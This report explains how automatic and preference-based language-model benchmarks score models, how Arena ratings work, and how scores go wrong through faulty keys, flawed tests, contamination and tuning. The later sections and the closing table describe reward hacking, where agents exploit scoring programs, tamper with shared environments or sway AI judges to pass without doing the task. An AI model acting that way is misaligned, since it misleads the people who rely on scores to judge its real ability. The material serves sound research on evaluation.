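# Automatic and preference-based benchmarks for language models: how each fails and how they compare

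## What are the two kinds of benchmark, and how does each produce a score?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers give to many models to compare them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products.

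Most benchmarks are either automatic or preference-based, depending on who or what judges the answers. In an automatic benchmark, a fixed program checks each answer mechanically, for example by comparing it with an answer key or running software tests on it. In a preference-based benchmark, a person or another AI model judges which of two answers is better.

### Answers that a program can check

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a typical automatic benchmark with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, and the answer key lists one letter as correct.

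One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers four answers: (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The prompt opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples to show the format, the question itself, and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the scoring program compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and takes the highest as the model's answer. The correct answer here is B, so a model gets one mark if it gives B the highest probability and none otherwise. The final score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's letter matches the answer key.

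Accuracy is easy to interpret because it has natural reference points. Random guessing among four options gives 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues reported 34.5% for crowd workers without special training and estimated about 89.8% for experts in each subject. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%.

Programming tasks have many correct solutions, so a benchmark can check them with software tests instead of an answer key with one correct letter. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task began as an issue, a written bug report or feature request, which the programmers of one of 12 Python projects later resolved. The model receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the project's code as it stood before the issue was resolved, 438,000 lines on average.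 It must write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The model does not see the tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

The scoring program applies the patch to the code and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the programmers' own repair and passed after it, check whether the patch fixes the problem. Every task has at least one. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after that repair, check whether the patch breaks something that used to work. The median task has 51 of these.

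A patch must pass every test in both sets. It can look quite different from the programmers' own and still succeed, because the tests check only how the code behaves. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial repair, a repair that breaks another function and a failure to produce any valid patch all score zero. A model's overall score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%, or about 45 tasks.

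People use their judgment to create both of these benchmarks, since someone has to decide that B is the right answer and someone has to write the tests. After that, nobody's opinion of a particular answer affects the score.

### Answers that have no key

Much of what people want from a chatbot is advice, explanation or prose, and these have no answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) chose multiple-choice questions because, they noted, free text is notoriously hard to evaluate. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) instead kept the questions open-ended and used people's votes in place of an answer key. Their site, which they built as members of a research collective called LMSYS, invited anyone to put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

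*Chatbot Arena* (2023), a progress report by LMSYS from the end of that year, includes some of the questions users typed, such as a request for five suggestions on how to write software with fewer bugs. A program could count the suggestions, but it could not tell whether an experienced programmer would find them useful, and two quite different lists might be equally good.

The site sends that question to two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The user can continue the conversation with both until one seems better. The user then votes for one of the answers, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes that a user casts after learning the names and votes between models that the user picked by name. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the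 research paper on the site, also describes a filter that removes conversations in which the name of a model or its developer comes up.

Voting for one of two answers is easier for users than marking an answer out of ten. Chiang and colleagues chose voting because thousands of strangers will not apply a grading scale in the same way, but each can say which answer they prefer. Even careful judges sometimes disagree. When the researchers had graduate students relabel a sample of votes and check the facts with a search engine, two of these experts agreed in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for another. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to questions with no true answer, where someone could argue for either response.

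The site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Its first ranking covered nine models and used about 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, in first place. The site moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The project became a company in 2025 and announced in January 2026 that it had shortened its name from LMArena to Arena. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users across the whole site, which also compares images, video and code. Developers can submit unreleased models, which appear in the voting under codenames. The company makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

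### Tests that an AI judge scores

Collecting votes from people takes time, so researchers often have a language model do the judging. In two early examples, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, models answer a fixed list of questions and GPT-4 grades or compares the answers. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's answer. Many papers call such tests automatic because no person takes part in the scoring.

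Calling a test "automatic" because an AI judge scores it hides what the test measures. Like an Arena user, an AI judge comparing two lists of advice on software bugs has no answer key. The judge records a preference, and it has its own biases. Chiang and colleagues similarly sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether the score rests on a true answer or on human preference, real or approximated. MMLU has fixed questions and an answer key, while the weekly programming contests on the site Codeforces have fresh questions and a mechanical check. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are preference-based like Arena, but their questions are fixed. It is clearer to keep the word "automatic" for tests that a fixed program scores, and to class tests as preference-based when an AI judge scores them without a key.

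### From votes to a score

A pile of votes does not yet amount to a ranking. A model might win 70% of its comparisons because it is strong, or because it mostly met weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, deals with this by giving each competitor a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

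P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is the constant 2.718... Two models of equal strength each win half the time. Adding the same amount to both strengths leaves the probability unchanged, so only the difference between them matters, and the zero point of the scale is a matter of convention.

Suppose that users compare A with B 100 times and A wins 64. The formula fits this result when e^a divided by e^b is 64/36, so a - b is the natural logarithm of 64/36, or about 0.575. If B beats C by the same margin, a - c is about 1.15, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time, even if no user has compared the two. A large leaderboard depends on such predictions. The 427 models on Arena's list form 90,951 possible pairs, so if nine million votes were spread evenly, there would be only about 100 per pair.

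No set of strengths fits real votes perfectly, so a computer searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. When LMSYS adopted the Bradley-Terry model, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

Arena then rescales the strengths to look like Elo ratings, the points that rank chess players. On this scale the same formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(-gap/400))

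where the gap is A's score minus B's score. One unit of Bradley-Terry strength equals about 174 points, so the difference of 0.575 in the example comes to 100 points. For a 100-point gap, 10^(-100/400) is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 gives 0.64. A wins about 64% of the time. For a 15-point gap the same steps give about 52%.

| Gap in Arena score | Expected share of wins for the higher model |
|---|---|
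| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 26 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The table helps in reading an actual leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon ranked second with 1,520. A 7-point lead means that users would prefer the top model in about 51 out of 100 comparisons. The leader would still lose to the tenth model, which had 1,501 points, about 46 times in 100. An Arena score means little on its own, unlike a score of 90% on MMLU, which is the share of questions answered correctly. Each Arena score also has a margin of chance error, so LMArena began to publish, next to each model's rank, the range of ranks it could plausibly hold.

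People still often call Arena's ratings "Elo", after the chess method the site used at first. Elo raises or lowers a rating after every game, in proportion to how far the result differed from the expected one. Recent games weigh more than old ones, which makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline. A released language model mostly stays the same, and LMSYS had the full record of votes, so in December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes together regardless of their order. LMSYS found the new ratings much more stable.

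The switch introduced the assumption that every model has one fixed strength, so LMSYS had to separate the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which it had previously pooled. The March version scored 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the March version. Users might really have preferred the older version, but LMSYS pointed out that the votes for the two came from different months. The users and their questions could have changed in between, and the March version had never been compared with models that were added later. Scores are comparable only if the models were tested on comparable samples of opponents and prompts. LMSYS put the March version back on the site to compare the two directly, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

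The mix of prompts matters because a model's advantage can vary greatly by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a newer GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on recommending films. On the Arena scale, those results correspond to gaps of almost 600 points and about 23 points. The samples are small and the models are old, but no single gap could describe both results. An Arena score is an average over the prompts users submit, so it can change when the prompts change, even if the model stays the same.

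Statistical adjustments help with part of this. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the leaderboard's published code, weights votes differently so that models with fewer comparisons are scored fairly. The choice of questions is harder to correct, because it depends on who visits the site and why. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The source of the votes has also changed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May 2026 the site began to count votes from conversations that start with one model and turn into a comparison partway through. These conversations have longer and harder prompts, and more of them involve programming.

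### Validity, reliability and Goodhart's law

Anyone who relies on an accuracy score or an Arena rating needs to know whether it is valid and, separately, whether it is reliable. A score is valid if it measures the ability or quality that people take it to measure. A written driving exam is a valid test of whether someone knows the traffic rules, but not of whether they can park. A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives about the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable.

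A measurement can be reliable without being valid, like a scale that always shows five kilograms too many. MMLU's validity as a test of medical knowledge depends on whether a model that picks the right letters also knows medicine. Arena is meant to test answer quality, so its validity depends on whether users vote based on quality or on some other feature of the answers.

Scores also become harder to trust once they affect reputations and sales. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. This applies to benchmarks because the companies with the most to gain from a high score also choose their models' training data and which version to release.

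## Why can an automatic score be wrong when nobody cheats?

An automatic benchmark applies the same check to every answer, so a mistake in the check affects every model's score. If the answer key lists C where the right answer is B, every model that answers B loses a mark. Mistakes like this are common even in well-known benchmarks.

### Wrong answer keys

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked questions from fifteen older benchmarks. One question, from a set of simple arithmetic problems called SVAMP, describes 28 cookies split equally among 14 bags, along with 86 candies, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The question gives the answer, 14, but the answer key has 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

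Other questions have no right answer. One from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gives the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. One of MMLU's high-school mathematics questions asks about a curve but leaves out the equations that define it. Vendrow and colleagues put the share of faulty questions in GSM8K at about 5%. The true share could be higher. They read only the questions on which at least one of several leading models disagreed with the key, so they would have missed any faulty question on which every model agreed with it.

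Questions written by experts also contain errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked every question and answer in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions contributed by specialists in many fields. Only 668 passed as they stood, 1,143 needed revision, and 689 remained uncertain. After the corrections, the scores of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 points on average. The 689 uncertain questions show how hard it is to check a very difficult exam, since few people can tell whether the answer key is right.

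An answer key generated by a program can be wrong because of a mistake in the program. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a benchmark of tax calculations whose instructions set a minimum of zero for one line of the form. The program that computed the answer key left out this rule, and adding it changed 27 of the 300 answers.

Even when the answer key is correct, the scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a physics benchmark. The problem is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth ball on top, each of weight P. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key has (√6/18)P. The two are equal (about 0.136P), but PHYBench's program compares how formulas are written and scored the answer zero.

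Ansari and colleagues had physicists review 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The questions came from three benchmarks built on existing exercises and exam-style problems. The physicists blamed the benchmark or its scoring program in 148 cases and the model in four.

### Tests that reject correct code

Software tests can be unfair in a similar way. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because some tasks in the original SWE-bench were nearly impossible. One task came from a bug report that a setting called "copy" had no effect in scikit-learn, a Python library. To pass, a patch had to display a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

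OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each. It dropped any task in which even one developer saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified version.

Developers adopted SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of programming ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The company ran its o3 model 64 times and selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every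 problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features the task does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One example of a narrow test comes from a task to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, read a certain kind of note in the code when it draws diagrams. The original programmers' solution included a function called "get_annotation", and the tests require a function with that name. The task description never mentions the name, so a patch that works but names the function differently fails.

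One wide test comes from sympy, a Python library for mathematics. Its programmers had fixed three bugs in one function at the same time. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI states clearly in its own post that the flawed tests rejected correct patches, but secondary accounts disagree on whether the tests mostly did this or accepted wrong ones. "Wide" tests demand too much, just as "narrow" tests do, although the word "wide" may suggest that they let too much through. OpenAI later renamed the two categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts".

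The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them, not the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. If a model cannot pass any of them by doing the work well, it can score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which the company took as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen test material during training.

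OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of the unfair tests and the contamination. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it asked other developers to stop reporting them too. Epoch AI, a research group that tests many models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

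### Tests that accept wrong code

OpenAI's audit was poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, since models rarely fail those. Other researchers looked for them by examining patches that had passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that a wrong patch can pass because the scoring program runs only the test files that the original programmers changed along with their fix. These files test the bug itself, but a patch can also break something they don't cover.

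*UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct, and 11 of 45 places in the benchmark's ranking changed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for code that the existing tests did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and used them to find gaps in the tests.

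The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands and edit files over many steps. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. Some of the new tests may themselves be too strict, so the exact share of bad patches is less certain than the fact that some were wrongly passed. Even a patch that passes a sound test may be unacceptable, since METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that many passing patches would not satisfy the programmers who maintain the projects.

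SWE-bench Verified therefore accepts some wrong solutions and rejects some correct ones. These errors may partly offset each other in an average score, but they can still change the ranking because they fall on different tasks and affect some models more than others.

After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

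Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. OpenAI traced both problems to the source of the tasks. Programmers write tests to check their own change to a project, often after a long discussion, rather than to judge every other possible solution.

### An agent that passed by doing nothing

Tests of agents are especially hard to score, because an agent can reach the right result in many ways, or appear to have reached it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a list of checks called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They based it on known faults in agent benchmarks, a survey of good practice, and their own experience of building such tests. It has three parts:

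- Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is supposed to test.
- Outcome validity means that a pass shows that the agent really completed the task.
- Reporting covers whether the benchmark's developers explain its weaknesses and how to interpret its scores.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The effects varied widely, and a flawed benchmark can still be useful. In WebArena, which tests the use of websites, faulty scoring raised results by at most 5.2 percentage points.

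The effect was much larger in tau-bench, which tests agents as customer service staff. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the agent should refuse. For these tasks, the scoring program checks that the booking records are unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that gave only empty replies. It could not look up a booking or read the ticket rules, but it left the records unchanged, so it passed all the impossible tasks and scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent running on GPT-4o.

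Benchmarks can also become unfair over time. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, and some of its tasks involve real websites. After its release, changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that the broken tasks lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

### Tasks narrower than the claim

People can read too much into a benchmark's score even when its answer keys and tests are perfect. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, and Epoch AI found that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of them in under an hour. The screening also favoured tasks with clear descriptions, which made the benchmark fairer but less like ordinary work, where engineers often have to find out what the problem is. A score of 80% therefore supports the claim that a model can repair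 most small, well-described faults in these projects, but not that it can do 80% of a software engineer's job.

Claims often go beyond the evidence. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new language model benchmarks. They selected 445, and 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was said to measure, what tasks it used and how it was scored. Most were scored at least partly by exact match with an answer key, although some used human ratings or AI judges.

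Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability or quality they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand differently. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

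These counts depend partly on the reviewers' judgment. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The counts therefore give a reliable general picture, but a difference of a few percentage points would mean little.

A benchmark that borrows its questions can test less than its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on these questions and still struggle with larger numbers, so its score would be a poor guide to its arithmetic in general.

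### Saturation

As models improve, mistakes in the test account for more of the marks they lose. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly loses those 50 marks and scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have given the key's wrong answer to at least 20 of those questions. It may have seen the key in training, or made the same mistakes as the person who wrote it.

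The wrong keys also make good models hard to tell apart. A model that answers 99% of the questions correctly, whether or not the key is right, would score about 94%. It would lose around 60 marks, 50 of them because the key is wrong. Halving the model's real mistakes would raise its score by only about half a point.

In four of the fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues checked, including GSM8K and SVAMP, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rate reported for leading models. The models must therefore have matched the answer key on some of the faulty questions.

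Researchers often retire a test once models score 95%, assuming that the remaining mistakes come from errors in the test. Vendrow and colleagues found that some of them were real model failures. One question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and asks what "it" refers to. The answer is the coffee, but most of the models they tested in January 2025 got it wrong. Those models are now old, but retiring the test at 95% would have hidden this weakness.

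A test can also reach its limit at a much lower score. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after an audit by Ansari and colleagues cut the test from 202 questions to 116. The model answered about 96 questions correctly before the audit and about 91 after, so its score rose because questions were removed, not because more answers were accepted. Removing those questions is fair if they were faulty, but the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept failing. Any faulty questions it happened to pass stayed in, which may have favoured it over other models.

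In the same audit, the physicists removed only one of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of advanced theory about solids and other materials, and repaired 29 others. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and removing one question could account for little of that increase.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when chance could explain the differences between its top models and their scores are close to the highest the test seems to allow. For each of 60 benchmarks, they took the gap between the first and fifth models and divided it by the gap's standard error, the typical size of its chance error. They turned this ratio, R, into an index:

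S = e^(-R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation.

That number depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the top model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth scores 93%, the index is 0.89, which is labeled high saturation. If all 1,000 questions were counted, it would be 0.03, which is labeled low. Akhtar and colleagues tried both methods and found that the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18.3% kept the same label. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

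Saturation tended to be higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more questions. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news. If a test is sound and covers the ability well, scores near the top mean that models have learned to do the task.

### Mistakes that people can find and fix

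The main argument for automatic benchmarks despite these failures is that anyone with access to a key or a test can inspect it, show that it is wrong and correct it. The right answer about the 14 bags of cookies is the same whatever the key has. A vote on Arena can't be checked this way. If a user prefers one list of advice to another, no document shows that the vote was a mistake, and the site cannot replace it with the right one.

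Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the June 2026 version, which dealt with errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, leaving 338.

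Statistics can help reviewers choose which questions to check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flags questions that strong models tend to miss and weak models tend to get right. Experts checked the flagged questions in nine benchmarks and found clear faults in up to 84% of them. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so it can also flag a good question that needs a different skill from the rest.

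Correcting a benchmark's questions can change its ranking of models substantially. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the questions were revised and second afterwards.

However, corrections take time and skill, and often come late. SWE-bench Verified was a corrected benchmark, and developers used it for 18 months before OpenAI announced what was wrong with it. Outsiders also need to see the questions to check them. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, so people outside Epoch AI have to rely largely on its review. Publishing the rest would make them easier to check, but would also let them into the training data of future models.

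## How can a model earn a high automatic score without the ability being tested?

A model can score well on a test without the ability being tested if the answers were in its training data, if its developer tuned it to the test, or if it exploited the scoring program. For example, in a benchmark where an agent must repair a bug, the model's training data may include the original programmers' repair. Its developer may have trained it on many similar repairs in the same format, so that it does well on these tasks but worse on slightly different ones. Or the agent may leave the bug unrepaired and make the scoring program record a pass.

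### Answers seen in training

Contamination can happen unintentionally. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and answers. Developers often remove documents that share long runs of words with a known test, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

A high score alone does not show contamination, because a model that knows the subject also scores well. Researchers can test for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. A model that has memorised answers should do worse on the new questions, while one that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both sets. The new questions must be as difficult as the originals, because otherwise a lower score may only mean that they are harder.

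*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The researchers had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from AI. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

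They checked in three ways that the sets were equally difficult:

- People looked at four old problems and one new one, and earned a reward for spotting the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Other people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.
- Two old models, trained on text from before GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

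Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, whatever their size. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. They may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

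A drop also doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more recent and more direct evidence. It looked for leaks in four public base models, which have finished their general training on text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. Base models often keep writing after they answer a question, so the researchers gave each one some solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it continue past its answer. The models sometimes wrote other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, although none of these questions appeared in the prompt.

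HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. After solving one of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with the benchmark's own solutions, and reproduced a typo, "examble".

A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it word for word, including any answer options and the reference answer. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the questions in HumanEval this way, 85.4% in the school science test OpenBookQA and 80.1% in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% in HumanEval, 0.8% in GSM8K and none in OpenBookQA.

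So many exact matches are hard to explain without contamination, but a low count does not rule it out. ERNIE leaked only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but more tests. This is probably because HumanEval+ has different reference solutions, so the model's output no longer matched exactly.

To see how far the leaks affected the ranking, the researchers recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong:

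| Base model | Usual average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last, and its GSM8K score drops from 91.21% to 17.21%. This shows that its lead depended on questions it had seen. It could probably have solved some of the leaked questions unaided, so last place does not show that it is the weakest of the four. Its adjusted GSM8K score is likely to be far below its real ability at school mathematics.

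Agents can also reproduce details of hidden tests that they were not given. One task in Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The task does not specify the pitch range allowed for each voice, but the hidden tests do. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four hidden ranges.

Music textbooks give typical ranges for each voice, so this example alone could reflect a good guess. However, an AI judge found possible hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. Guessing is also a harder explanation to support for an earlier result from Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who edited tasks to contradict a hidden rule and found that the newer model kept following the original rule.

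The effect of contamination on scores varies between benchmarks. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated how much it had raised the scores of the ten highest-ranked entries on two bug-fixing benchmarks. Without contamination, the share of bugs fixed fell by up to 11.8% of its original value on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. On Multi-SWE-bench, the average fall was about 20% for easy bugs and 40% for medium ones. Memorised answers therefore seem to matter most on tasks that models would otherwise struggle to solve. The two benchmarks are hard to compare, though, because the entries on Multi-SWE-bench used older models.

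### Tuning to the test

A developer can raise a model's score without using any of the test questions. It can train the model on thousands of practice questions in the same style, teach it the answer format that the scoring program expects, or make several versions and release the one that scores best. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing". Some of it is ordinary teaching, since practice at school arithmetic can make a model better at the subject. The higher score is misleading when the improvement disappears on slightly different tasks.

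The GSM1k study found signs of this. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. Models that assigned it a higher probability also tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the models identically.

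Some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training in mathematics, had one of the largest drops but gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra training exposed it to the correct solution steps but not the problems. A drop is therefore not proof of contamination. The Llemma models' public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet these models showed almost no drop, so a little contamination does not always raise a score.

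A newer example is the programming benchmark DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks were new at release because its developers wrote them from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, makes small changes to 89 of these tasks, such as requiring lowercase file names, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original version to 62.5% on the changed one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

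These drops suggest that the models had adapted to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Two models from different companies lost similar amounts, as we would expect if the tasks were harder. Comparisons like this need checks like those Zhang and colleagues ran with human solvers.

### Exploiting the scoring program

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied how far agent benchmarks allow it. They reviewed known cases and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes:

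| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent works in the same environment as the scorer, so its changes can affect the scoring. |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the solution during the test. |
| Running the agent's material | The scorer runs code or data that the agent supplied. |
| An AI judge open to manipulation | Text in the agent's answer can influence the judge. |
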